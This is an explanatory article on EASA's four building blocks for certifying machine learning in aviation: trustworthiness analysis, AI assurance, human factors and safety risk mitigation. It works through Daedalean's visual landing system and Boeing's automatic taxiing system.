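# EASA's four building blocks of AI trustworthiness

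## The four building blocks and why EASA arranged them this way

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the EU body that certifies aircraft and aviation equipment, drafts common safety rules and approves organisations that work under them. Since 2018 it has been working on how to decide whether machine learning software is safe enough to help fly an aircraft or direct air traffic. The older rules were not written with such software in mind, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. EASA sorts everything that an applicant (the organisation asking for approval) has to show into four "building blocks" of AI trustworthiness: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors for AI, and AI safety risk mitigation.

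The main text is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the second issue of a concept paper, published in March 2024. In it, EASA gives applicants advance notice of what it expects to ask of them, as numbered "objectives". Where it can, it adds "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting an objective that it expects to accept. The paper is not binding, because formal rulemaking was still to come, and EASA does not guarantee that following it will earn an approval. However, EASA may make parts of it binding for a single project by writing them into that project's certification terms. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already doing this through special conditions. Draft rules of November 2025 and a proposed third issue of June 2026 bring the scheme closer to law.

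### What each block covers

The trustworthiness analysis begins by describing who will use the application, for which tasks, in what operating conditions, and how the person and the machine will divide the work. The safety, information security and ethics assessments build on that description.

AI assurance covers the engineering of the system. Its core is learning assurance, a set of planned actions showing that developers found and corrected errors in the learning process. The evidence must also show that the model performs as required, including on new data (generalisation) and in adverse conditions (robustness). The block also covers explainability for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want detail on a model's inner workings, and the recording of data in service to monitor safety and reconstruct accidents.

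The human factors for AI building block focuses on the end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. Operational explainability gives that person information about how the system reached its result, with timing and detail suited to the task. Other objectives cover teamwork between people and machines, voice and gesture interfaces, human error and system failure.

AI safety risk mitigation deals with the residual risk left when an applicant can only partly meet the assurance or explainability objectives. Under objectives SRM-01 and SRM-02, the applicant decides whether that risk needs an extra layer of protection and, if so, provides one.

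EASA describes the trustworthiness analysis as a gate to the other three blocks, and every application goes through it in full. The agency draws the other blocks with dials, which it calls potentiometers, to show that the depth of work can vary with the AI level (how much authority the machine holds) and the assurance level (how much rigour is needed given the severity of a failure). Both levels come out of the trustworthiness analysis, so mistakes there can affect the other blocks. An applicant who skimped on the safety assessment might arrive at too low an assurance level and then do too little work on the other three.

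EASA gives each objective one of three grades for each assurance level. Depending on the grade, the applicant must satisfy the objective with independence, meaning that someone other than the developer does the checking, must simply satisfy it, or may choose whether to satisfy it. The AI level matters most for human factors. Existing guidelines on interface design are enough for a system that only enriches what a pilot sees. Operational explainability objectives apply once the system supports decisions, and the teamwork objectives apply only once it can act. Explainability for engineers and investigators matters at every AI level, so its requirements depend mainly on the assurance level.

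"In full" has two qualifications. An applicant whose system has no bearing on fairness between people records that finding and does no further work on fairness. The depth of the security work can also vary in domains that grade security separately.

Results from AI assurance flow back into the assessments, so the word "gate" is also misleading in suggesting that an applicant passes them only once. For instance, to estimate how often a model will fail in operation, an applicant may take the error measured on the training sample and add the generalisation gap, an estimate of how much worse the model does on new data. If the resulting safety margin is too wide to accept, the applicant has to constrain the training further or change the system's architecture. EASA warns that such errors are averages over all inputs, so a model with an acceptable average can still perform badly in some region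 of the input space.

### Reasons for the design

Conventional aviation software relies on development assurance. Engineers do not calculate how often code will fail, because in this tradition only hardware fails at random. Instead, they write requirements, trace each one through the design into the code, and test back up the same chain. The rigour of this process is the evidence that few errors remain. A neural network cannot be traced in this way, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and the network's behaviour depends on its training data and how it was trained. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0* (2020), EASA cautiously wrote that traceability "may become more challenging", but concluded that existing methods could not deal with the layers of a design that rely on learning. Requirements still apply to the system as a whole, and conventional methods still govern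 the hardware and core software that run the finished model.

The roadmap gives the example of an image classifier that told wolves from dogs with fairly good accuracy by looking for snow in the background. The fault did not show in the accuracy figure, and EASA thought that perhaps only an analysis of the features inside the network could expose it. So an applicant needs evidence about the data, the performance and the model's inner workings. Determinism does not help much, because a network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, but its output for a new input can still be surprising.

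EASA kept the existing principles of safety and security assessment, both already mandatory in aviation, and supplemented them. In the safety assessment, the applicant must now also define metrics for the model's performance, list the ways it can fail and plan for inputs from outside the conditions it was built for. The applicant must also separate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in knowledge and shrinks with suitable extra data, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from randomness such as sensor noise and can't be fully eliminated. The risk should be no higher than with an equivalent conventional system.

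The security supplement covers attacks specific to machine learning. An attacker can corrupt the training data, make tiny changes to an input that produce large changes in the output, or send a model many crafted queries to learn how it behaves. EASA concedes that no known protection works in every case and that defences may lose effectiveness faster than in standard aviation technology. It therefore wants systems to fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

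Ethics was the new element. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI: accountability, transparency, human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and data governance, fairness, and the well-being of society and the environment. The guidelines are not binding, but EASA chose to apply them to aviation, and the trustworthiness analysis connects them to the technical work. In EASA's view, an applicant who meets the technical objectives has already dealt with robustness, transparency, and most of human oversight.

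The rest of the ethics-based assessment consists of more specific duties. Under EASA's objectives, the applicant must comply with data-protection law, guard against unfair bias that could affect safety, tell end users that they are dealing with AI, and analyse the system's environmental impact. The applicant must also identify the new skills staff will need and the existing ones they may lose. One objective is oddly absolute in stating that the system should bear "no risk" of creating overreliance, emotional attachment or addictive behaviour, or of manipulating its user. Hardly any automation could meet that literally. EASA applies a milder test, accepting reliance as long as the end user can still oversee the system. Some questions, such as the effect on employment, fall outside EASA's remit and go to other authorities.

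*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a survey in which EASA asked aviation professionals about their comfort with, trust in and acceptance of eight hypothetical uses of AI. Two thirds rejected at least one of the eight, though rejecting a single use is weak evidence of general scepticism. Respondents had no very clear opinion on the scenarios as a whole, but they strongly favoured regulation in every case.

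EASA added the fourth block because it expects that, for some applications, applicants will be unable to open the "black box" far enough to meet every objective for learning assurance and explainability, the second and third blocks. It also notes that aviation has little service experience with AI. EASA lets applicants mitigate the remaining risk instead of refusing all such applications, but mitigation cannot make up for missing work in the trustworthiness analysis. This limit makes sense because that analysis includes the safety assessment, where the applicant must show that the mitigation works.

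The scope of mitigation is less clear. In its overview of the blocks, EASA applies it to unmet objectives in both AI assurance and human factors. In the detailed chapter, EASA restricts it to learning assurance and explainability, which would leave out the objectives on teamwork, interfaces and human error. The narrower wording matches the older names of the blocks and may be left over from them.

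### From "explainability" to "human factors"

In the 2020 roadmap, the two middle blocks were "learning assurance" and "explainability". EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, the first issue of the concept paper, kept those names in December 2021. While writing that guidance, the agency found that explainability covered two different needs. An engineer or investigator needs to know how inputs lead to outputs, where the model's limits are and whether it has a hidden bias. A pilot needs to know whether to act on the current output, and a map of network activations would not help with that decision.

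EASA renamed both blocks in 2023 and divided explainability between them. The part meant for engineers joined learning assurance, which became AI assurance. The part meant for end users became the first element of human factors for AI. The second change became necessary as systems moved from assisting a person to working alongside one. When a machine can make decisions and carry them out, explaining its outputs is not enough. The person and the machine also need to divide tasks, detect each other's mistakes and hand work back and forth.

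The assurance block's wider name also fits a wider subject. The 2020 roadmap concentrated on machine learning. By 2023 some applicants were returning to systems built on explicit rules and knowledge because they found aviation's safety standards hard to meet with trained models, and EASA extended its roadmap to cover these systems, statistical methods and hybrids. The guidance has expanded more slowly, and Issue 02 still covers only machine learning. It deals mainly with supervised learning (from labelled examples) and includes a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and any model that continues to learn after approval.

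### AI levels

The AI level describes how decisions and actions are divided between the end user and the machine. Issue 02 defines six levels but gives objectives only for the first four.

| AI level | What the system does | Authority of the end user | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | Predicting or organising information for display |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend |
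| 2A | Takes directed decisions and acts automatically | Full | Continuing an automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares and reassigns tasks |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | Drones in a fleet, any of which an operator can stop after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | No end user takes part in the operation |

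Levels 1 and 2 differ in who decides and who acts. At Level 1, the end user makes the decision. At Level 2, the system can carry out actions itself. If it automatically carries out a course of action that the pilot has decided on, that still counts as Level 2A. The end user must be able to intervene in every action the system takes. At Level 3A, the end user can intervene only when safety requires it.

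EASA classifies a system by the highest level it can reach, and that classification is fixed. On ordinary scales of automation, by contrast, a system may move up and down during a flight. When in doubt, the applicant assumes the higher level. EASA also warns against splitting a system into small functions before classifying it, because nobody oversees each low-level function separately and the split would raise the level artificially.

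### Assurance levels and the limits on acceptance

EASA treats the AI level as largely independent of criticality. A Level 1A display leaves every decision to the pilot, but it can still be safety-critical if the pilot would act on false information. The assurance level reflects this criticality. Aircraft use the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. Air traffic management uses the software assurance level (SWAL), which runs from 1, the most demanding, to 4. EASA also lists a third scale, labelled AL, from 1 to 5.

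The limits apply to what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, a bounded set of hardware or software items that includes at least one trained model and the processing before and after it.

| Scale | Supervised learning: levels EASA will not accept at first | Unsupervised learning: the only level it will accept at first |
|---|---|---|
| DAL | A and B | D |
| SWAL | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| AL | 1, 2 and 3 | 5 |

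An applicant has to use the limit for its own domain's scale, because these limits do not convert from one scale to another. EASA's mapping puts AL 3 in the same column as DAL C and SWAL 2, yet for supervised learning DAL C is acceptable while AL 3 and SWAL 2 are not.

EASA says it is cautious because there is little operating experience with its guidance and because some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels lack agreed means of compliance. Unsupervised learning faces stricter limits because some of those means, including ways to quantify how far performance may drop on new data, are even less mature. EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside an AI/ML constituent, which designers of conventional systems can sometimes do by adding independent items. For now, therefore, a trained model on an aircraft cannot by itself perform a function whose failure would be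 catastrophic or hazardous. EASA intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

### Objections from KU Leuven

In *Flying High for AI?*, KU Leuven legal researchers Emanuilov and Dheu (2021) objected to the first roadmap's definition of AI as any technology that appears to emulate human performance. They argued that this also describes plain automation, and that AI is distinguished by its pursuit of a goal that people have set. They also complained that the roadmap used "AI" and "machine learning" almost interchangeably. EASA's 2023 definition, borrowed from the proposed EU AI Act, directly addresses the first objection by referring to "human-defined objectives". The second roadmap's wider scope nominally addresses the complaint about terminology, but the detailed guidance still covers only machine learning.

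Emanuilov and Dheu had deeper doubts about "trustworthiness". They found the notion vague and argued that a technical artefact cannot earn trust, which belongs to the institutions that assess a system and manage its risks. EASA has since made its use of the word far less vague by setting numbered objectives. These don't address the second objection, because EASA still treats trustworthiness as something an AI application can have. The disagreement may matter less in practice, however, because most of the objectives call for evidence that an authority can inspect, which helps support trust in the authority's verdict.

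The two researchers also wanted EASA to reconcile any AI standards with existing automation standards, and to consider regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) and the use of AI in certification. There has been progress on standards. EASA builds on established methods of safety assessment and cockpit design, and it explains how AI levels differ from levels of automation, but industry bodies were still writing the AI-specific standards when Issue 02 appeared. The four blocks include neither sandboxes nor AI-driven certification.

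Liability is the objection EASA has most clearly postponed. Emanuilov and Dheu thought trust in AI-enabled aviation would depend on settling who is responsible for harm. EASA considers accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2, because the end user keeps oversight and remains accountable for the operation. That reasoning does not hold at Level 3, where authority passes to the machine, and EASA left the question to later guidance.

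## The first three blocks applied to a camera-based landing system

The longest aircraft example in EASA's guidance is a visual landing system from the Swiss company Daedalean. It uses a camera on a small aircraft to find a runway and guide the pilot towards it. EASA and Daedalean studied the system between July 2019 and March 2020 in a joint project, Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN), which produced the W-shaped development process behind EASA's learning assurance objectives. A second CoDANN project, which ended in May 2021, examined how to move a trained network onto flight hardware and how to explain its output, using a system that detects other aircraft as its example.

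Meanwhile, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran its own project on the landing system, with test flights in Florida. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe that work on behalf of Daedalean, the system's developer, in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, so the test figures below are the company's own. EASA's example draws on both projects.

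### What the trustworthiness analysis passes on

The end user is the pilot of a private aircraft, flying by sight in daylight and clear weather. The system highlights the hard-surface runways in view, and the pilot selects one or relies on a flight plan that already names the runway. During the final descent, the display shows the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the glide slope, the straight path the aircraft should follow down. Instrument landing systems give similar guidance by radio, but they need equipment on the ground.

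The system uses two neural networks. The first finds runways in a 12-megapixel image. The second takes a small crop around the selected runway and estimates six geometric quantities, from which conventional software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation. A conventional filter then smooths the result from frame to frame. In a single image, a wide, distant runway can look the same as a narrow, close one, so the software looks up the runway's width in a database.

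EASA classifies the system as Level 1A because it only displays information and suggests no action. Connecting it to an autopilot would probably raise it to Level 2 or higher and would make more severe failures possible.

Even as a display, the system can contribute to failures up to "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. EASA's example does not specify an assurance level, but a hazardous failure would ordinarily call for DAL B, which Issue 02 does not yet accept for supervised learning. An applicant would have to justify a lower level or wait for EASA to relax the limit, and the example does not discuss this conflict. The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) already deals with a related system at DAL A, the highest level.

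The analysis also sets the operating conditions. Balduzzi and colleagues limit guidance to between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, at approach angles of 2.5° to 8° and no more than 5° to either side. The sun must be more than 5° above the horizon and visibility at least 4 km.

For performance, EASA proposes precision (the share of detections that really are runways) and recall (the share of real runways that the system finds). It also proposes the Jaccard distance, which measures how poorly the predicted box around a runway overlaps the true one. EASA sets no target values for these metrics.

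### From operating conditions to an ODD

EASA starts the ODD with the pilot's operating conditions, which are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance, time of day and weather. It adds the brightness and contrast of the image because the network receives only pixels. Balduzzi and colleagues give sample requirements of brightness between 30 and 140, contrast between 25 and 95, and sharpness above 4.5.

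It is much less clear how an applicant should get from "visibility of at least 4 km" to a range of contrast values. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for this but prescribes no tools or methods. The paper proposes five steps: describe the intended operation, tabulate the system's operating conditions, divide its functions among components, derive the ODD, and use the ODD to guide the model's architecture. Each step produces a document that the next one uses, so an assessor can trace an ODD parameter back to its origin.

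Werner and colleagues tried the method on a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress very large tables of precalculated advice. It produced a more detailed ODD than earlier attempts at the same problem, which is useful, though a detailed ODD can still omit a condition that matters. The framework addresses seven of EASA's objectives, and they say it cannot support a complete assurance case by itself.

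The landing example has a traceability problem. EASA defines the input as 512 by 512 pixel colour images, but the system in the FAA project fed the full camera image to one network and a 128 by 128 pixel crop to the other. A real applicant would have to resolve this discrepancy, because the ODD, the data and the test results must all refer to the same input.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers draw conventional development as a V that runs from requirements down to code and back up through tests. The W-shaped process keeps the upper part of the V for the whole system and replaces the bottom with two smaller Vs. In the first, developers train a model and verify it on their own computers. In the second, they transfer it to the aircraft's hardware and verify it again.

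**Requirements.** Engineers allocate some of the system's requirements to the item that contains the network. In the landing system, for example, the network must process an image in under 5 milliseconds, which is an ordinary software requirement. It must also report its uncertainty, which affects the choice of model. The brightness range determines which images the developers need to collect.

**Data management.** Balduzzi and colleagues used more than 200,000 real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, plus more than 30,000 synthetic ones. A trained person needed about 20 seconds to annotate an image, or over 1,100 hours for all the real ones. They used about 85% of the images for training and expanded these to roughly 100 million samples by cropping, rotating and changing the brightness.

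Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a purely random split would test the network on near-copies of its training images. The developers therefore also kept whole approaches out of the training data and, for a harder test, whole runways.

Showing that such data cover the ODD is difficult. EASA managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting its assurance objectives. Its experiments covered speech recognition for air traffic control, detection of aircraft damage in photographs, and collision avoidance for drones. *MLEAP*, the executive summary of the project's final report (Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, May 2024), concludes that none of the tools tested could isolate the completeness or representativeness of a data set. The tools helped to structure an assessment, but experts still had to interpret the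 results.

**Learning process management and training.** Before training, developers choose the type of model, the training method, the performance metrics and the target values. Setting the targets first stops them from choosing whatever standard the finished model meets. They then train the model by trial and correction. In a simplified account of the runway detector's training, the first model memorised its training images and did badly on others. The second, a simpler model trained on more varied images, did poorly on both. In the third attempt, changing the learning rate during training narrowed the gap. The fourth, with further image variations and a lower learning rate, reached the target.

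**Learning process verification.** The main question here is generalisation. Learning theory expresses the desired guarantee as

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

where E_in is the average error on the training data, E_out is the expected error over all inputs in the ODD, ε is the tolerated gap between them, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With enough representative data, developers can in principle make ε as small as they like.

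The results for the second network show why the choice of held-back data matters. The table gives its errors for one of the six quantities, the threshold distance, which helps locate the near end of the runway in the image. The developers took these figures after 275 rounds of training to illustrate their metrics. The last column gives the share of errors that fell within the network's estimated uncertainty (one standard deviation), which should be about 68%.

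| Images held back from training | Median error (pixels) | 95th-percentile error (pixels) | Errors within stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| Whole approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| Whole approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| Whole approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Whole runways | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

The median error was about eleven times as large on unfamiliar runways as on random images. The network was also badly overconfident on those runways, which is worrying because the system relies partly on the network's uncertainty estimates to decide when to withhold guidance.

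These are validation results, and developers consult validation data repeatedly while choosing a model. The process calls for a separate test set that they have never used. EASA's example describes such a set and treats its results as recorded. But Balduzzi and colleagues say they omitted it and used the validation data instead, because the system was still in its design phase and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money. The example therefore shows how an applicant would verify generalisation but does not complete the verification.

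EASA also asks for a quantified generalisation bound, a mathematical limit on the generalisation gap. Belkacem and colleagues obtained precise bounds for networks of moderate size, but their results for deep networks were inconclusive. Since the landing system uses deep networks, this is a serious obstacle. In its example, EASA proposes combining bounds based on measured performance with bounds based on the model's complexity, but gives no resulting figure.

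There is even less evidence on robustness. The developers blurred parts of the image to see which areas influenced the output, and they calculated how errors in the six quantities would affect the estimated position. Both analyses can expose weaknesses, but neither measures performance across the full range of adverse conditions. Belkacem and colleagues found that current methods can mostly verify robustness only around particular inputs. Formal proofs provide stronger evidence than statistical tests but are difficult to apply to large networks. Statistical tests can be used on large networks, but their results depend on which samples the tester chooses. Belkacem and colleagues still judged EASA's robustness and stability requirements applicable if applicants combine methods.

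**Implementation and verification on the aircraft.** Moving a model to flight hardware can change its behaviour, for example if engineers reduce the numerical precision of its weights to save memory. Engineers must therefore repeat the main checks on the converted model and test it with the surrounding software. EASA's example mostly describes what an applicant would do at this stage, because the test aircraft carried uncertified commercial hardware.

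On 31 March 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues tested the system over 18 approaches in Florida. It generally performed well on runways from the training data, which did not include Vero Beach airport. On one Vero Beach runway, the system guided two of four approaches well. On the other two, it also detected a parallel runway, reported very high uncertainty and gave no guidance. It handled a second Vero Beach runway well despite sun glare. During cruise, it once briefly mistook a river with two bridges for a runway.

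Finally, someone independent of the developers checks that they used the data properly, that the test set stayed out of training, and that the data match the requirements. Conventional verification of the whole system follows.

### What the pilot sees

For operational explainability, the landing system's prototype display shows an enlarged view of the runway with the detected corners marked. If the marks sit exactly on the real corners, the guidance should be accurate, whatever happened inside the network. EASA calls this a powerful explanation, and it suits a busy pilot, who can check it at a glance.

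The explanation has a gap. During a test flight's approach to Vero Beach, the database held a slightly wrong runway width, so the system underestimated the aircraft's distance and height. Marks on the runway corners cannot reveal this error because it enters the calculation after the network has located the runway. Balduzzi and colleagues state that their check assumes correct runway data. The explanation covers only the network, so the database needs its own assurance.

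The pilot's information also includes a warning when the system is outside its limits. In EASA's example, the system disables its output when uncertainty is high or when an image looks unlike the data it was built for. The developers had not finished the detector for unfamiliar images and switched it off for the flights, so the flights provide little evidence about whether that warning would come in time.

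### What the example leaves out

EASA says its examples test whether the guidance is practical and need not meet every objective. In this example, the two projects did not explicitly capture the full system and item requirements, though EASA says a real assessment would need them. The security discussion covers stored data and cloud training but does not analyse attacks on the camera's input. The example includes no ethics-based assessment. The objectives on teamwork do not apply at Level 1A.

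Despite these omissions, EASA considers that the assurance and explainability objectives "can be fully covered" and therefore sees no need for the fourth block. This judgement about what a complete project could achieve looks optimistic, given the missing test set, the inconclusive bounds for deep networks and the errors on unfamiliar runways.

### From a failure rate to an error rate

The landing example gives no numbers for the hardest handover, from safety assessment to model development. The safety assessment produces a tolerable failure rate for the aircraft, while developers need an error rate for a model that processes single images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through the conversion for a simpler system, which warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign.

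A malfunction of the alert counts as minor, so the safety assessment allows one per thousand flight hours. A fault tree, which divides a failure among its possible causes, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs the machine-learning component misses. Adjusting for an average of two signs per four-hour flight gives a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000 taxi operations.

The system does not depend on a single image. With a taxi speed of 30 knots, detection from 85 metres and three seconds for the pilot to react, it has time to process 12 images. It confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection, so it fails if 7 or more are misses. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

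P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, which brings the failure probability down to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would then be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

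That generous allowance assumes that the images are independent, but consecutive images of the same sign are not. If low sun hid the sign in all 12 images whenever it hid it in one, a 10% miss rate per image would become a 10% failure rate for the system, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges the dependence and says the assumption is only for setting requirements, while verification must use realistic, correlated images. This is a reasonable way to get a first number, but meeting the 0.1 requirement does not show that the system is safe enough. Someone still has to test the system-level target, and showing a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss.

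The same difficulty affects the amount of test data. For a generalisation tolerance of 0.012 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding it, Pai calculates a minimum of 26,393 independent samples. The landing project collected about 20,000 images in Florida, but they came from only about 40 approaches. Images from one approach share the same runway, light and weather, so they carry much less information than the same number of unrelated images.

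Pai's method would need more work before it could supply the landing system's missing targets. It covers missed signs but not false alarms, an omission that Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic, and it leaves robustness for later. It also handles yes-or-no answers, whereas the landing network estimates six continuous quantities. For continuous estimates, Balduzzi and colleagues set limits on the size of errors over sequences of frames and analyse how the filter handles errors that persist from one frame to the next. The landing system would also start from a stricter target, because its failures can be hazardous, while failures of Pai's alert are minor.

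## Managing the remaining risk in an automatic taxiing system

In the landing example, where the pilot flies the aircraft and the system only adds to a display, EASA saw no need for the fourth block. Boeing's experimental automatic taxiing system is a harder case. It takes radio instructions from ground control, plans a route and drives an airliner between the gate and the runway while the pilots watch. A wrong output can make the aircraft move incorrectly until a person or another system intervenes.

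### The two objectives

EASA's two reasons for the block are aviation's lack of service experience with AI and the difficulty of opening the "black box". The first may weaken sooner, because years of safe taxiing would add experience but would not make a network's weights easier to read.

Objective SRM-01 asks the applicant to decide whether it has met enough of the learning assurance and explainability objectives, or whether it needs "an additional dedicated layer of protection". The applicant should consider:

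- how far it has met the explainability objectives
- how far it has met the learning assurance objectives
- any relevant service experience
- the AI level, since a higher level makes mitigation more likely to be necessary
- the criticality of the AI/ML constituent, for the same reason

EASA attaches no weights or thresholds to these factors, so two applicants with the same evidence could reach different conclusions. It does tell applicants to review purely qualitative analyses and to match the mitigation to both the risk they can estimate and what remains unknown.

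The applicant makes this decision after defining the activities in the other blocks, possibly long before it has their results. Deciding early is sensible because a monitor may need its own sensors and wiring, which are hard to add late. But the model may do worse in verification than the applicant expected. A careful applicant would then revisit the decision, although the objective does not explicitly require it.

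If SRM-01 shows that mitigation is needed, the applicant provides it under SRM-02. EASA names two means it expects to accept. The first is a monitor that checks the constituent's output in real time. If the output is unacceptable, the system takes the AI out of effect, which EASA calls passivation, and a conventional backup takes over. Engineers often call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. The second is to let the end user switch off the AI function to avoid being distracted by erroneous outputs.

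The applicant evaluates the mitigation in the safety assessment and, if necessary, sets safety requirements for it. These may include a suitable degree of independence from the AI/ML constituent. For example, a monitor that uses the same camera as the network may fail at the same time.

Both objectives appear to be optional only at the lowest assurance level (DAL D, SWAL 4 or AL 5). If so, unsupervised learning systems could skip the fourth block, because EASA will at first accept them only at that level.

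EASA also mentions a longer-term idea, "licensing" an AI-based agent, but doesn't list it among the means for SRM-02 or set out a procedure. The name suggests an analogy with pilots, who earn a licence by showing competence in training and tests. The analogy is imperfect because an examiner who watches a pilot land well at several airports can reasonably expect a decent landing at another, whereas the landing network did far worse on unfamiliar runways. A licence for such a system would therefore need to state where it had been shown to work.

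The block's objectives, means and limits are nearly identical to those in EASA's first issue in 2021, which covered only Level 1. A pilot can switch off a distracting display and keep flying as before, but if the system being switched off is steering, the pilot has to take over a moving aircraft, perhaps in the middle of a turn. Issue 02 extended the guidance to such systems but added nothing to this block about how the handover should work. Applicants have to look for help in the human factors objectives, which cover alerts and recovery from failures.

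### Why mitigation cannot fill gaps in the first block

EASA does not argue for its rule that mitigation can never make up for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments, but there are good reasons for it.

The safety assessment identifies the failures that matter and how severe they are. An applicant needs it to determine which outputs the monitor has to catch, how quickly the monitor has to act and how reliable it has to be.

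A gap in the security assessment creates a similar problem, because without studying how an attacker could reach the system, nobody can tell whether the same attack would disable the monitor. Many of the ethical duties are unrelated to faulty outputs. A monitor that stops an aircraft before a collision does not prevent unlawful use of personal data or the loss of pilots' skills through lack of practice.

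Learning assurance gaps are different because the applicant can describe the danger without explaining its cause. For example, an engineer may be unable to prove how often a network will miss a baggage cart but still know what happens when it does. The engineer can then design a second system to stop the aircraft.

### What EASA has published about the taxiing system

The taxiing case comes from a joint project that was still under way when Issue 02 appeared. Boeing describes a machine-learning subsystem that detects and classifies objects and markings, and a control subsystem that uses this information to operate the steering, thrust and brakes.

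In EASA's example, an airliner has just landed at Seattle-Tacoma. The system processes the controller's taxi clearance, permission to follow a given route, and reads it back over the radio. It then locates the aircraft on an airport map and displays a planned route. The pilots confirm the route and activate the system. During taxiing, the system detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and can stop, follow or go around them. Boeing planned to add cameras to help classify objects. The aircraft stops at the lines that protect runways unless its clearance allows it to continue.

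The pilots can override or disconnect the system at any time. They keep final authority over the aircraft's movement, and they decide whether conditions are suitable for automatic taxiing. The pilot who would normally taxi the aircraft monitors the system instead.

The developers began their hazard analysis with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In STPA, analysts model a system as a set of control loops, then look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, such as "continue" when another aircraft is crossing ahead. The published example includes the control loops and each controller's responsibilities, but not the unsafe commands or their causes. Identifying these would give a designer much of what they need to specify a monitor.

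The example classifies the system as Level 2A because it carries out a predefined task for the crew, and tasks do not shift between the two as they would at Level 2B. However, the system reads back clearances without asking the pilots first, which gives it some authority of its own. The example treats this as too small a departure from Level 2A to change the classification, on the grounds that a system belongs at the level it most closely matches. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with EASA's general rule of choosing the higher level when in doubt.

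The classification matters here because the AI level is one of the considerations under SRM-01. Passivation is also limited, because disconnecting the system can stop the aircraft but cannot retract a readback that the controller has already heard. Someone has to correct any error in it over the radio.

### Applying the fourth block to the taxiing system

EASA's example ends with the AI level. It includes no safety assessment, assurance level or decision under SRM-01, so the application of the block below is reconstructed from the published description.

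Explainability looks fairly strong for the pilots, who can see the system's intentions and its picture of the surroundings in real time. A more detailed log would support later analysis, but neither the log nor the real-time view would necessarily explain why a network failed to detect a particular vehicle. Learning assurance would probably face the same obstacles as in the landing system, especially showing that the data cover the operating conditions and bounding the errors of deep networks.

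There is little service experience with automatic taxiing. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports demonstrations on a Cessna Caravan, which is far smaller than the airliner in EASA's example. The system's AI level is high enough for it to act by itself. The criticality of an error depends on where it happens. A wrong turn on an empty taxiway may only cause a delay, but entering a runway in front of a departing aircraft could kill everyone on both aircraft.

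These considerations clearly favour mitigation, the fourth block, but it can help only a system that falls within EASA's initial limits. If the safety assessment assigned the network DAL A or B, EASA would not accept it under those limits, and adding a monitor would not justify a lower level.

The pilots' ability to disconnect the system resembles EASA's second means of mitigation, the off switch. However, every Level 2 system must already let the end user override it, so the same control probably does not count as an additional layer. The control also works only if a pilot notices the error in time. At 30 knots, the top taxi speed in the example, the aircraft covers about 46 metres before braking starts, based on the three seconds that Pai allowed for a pilot's reaction.

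Pilots may also find it hard to keep paying close attention. EASA expects people to accept wrong AI outputs without question more often as systems move from Level 1B to Level 2A. Automatic taxiing is expected to reduce the crew's workload, but the safeguard requires a pilot to keep watching a task that usually goes well. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

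An automatic monitor would therefore be the stronger choice, with the pilots as a further safeguard. It could use conventional software to compare the aircraft's position with the confirmed route, enforce speed limits and check that the aircraft has permission to cross each runway line. A separate distance sensor could check for solid objects in the aircraft's path. If a check failed, the monitor would block the AI's commands, apply the brakes through the existing control system and alert the pilots, who would then taxi by hand.

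Unlike an aircraft in flight, a taxiing aircraft can often respond safely by stopping. But stopping on an active runway may be more dangerous than continuing to move. The designers would need a different response there, such as immediately handing control to the pilots with enough warning for them to clear the runway.

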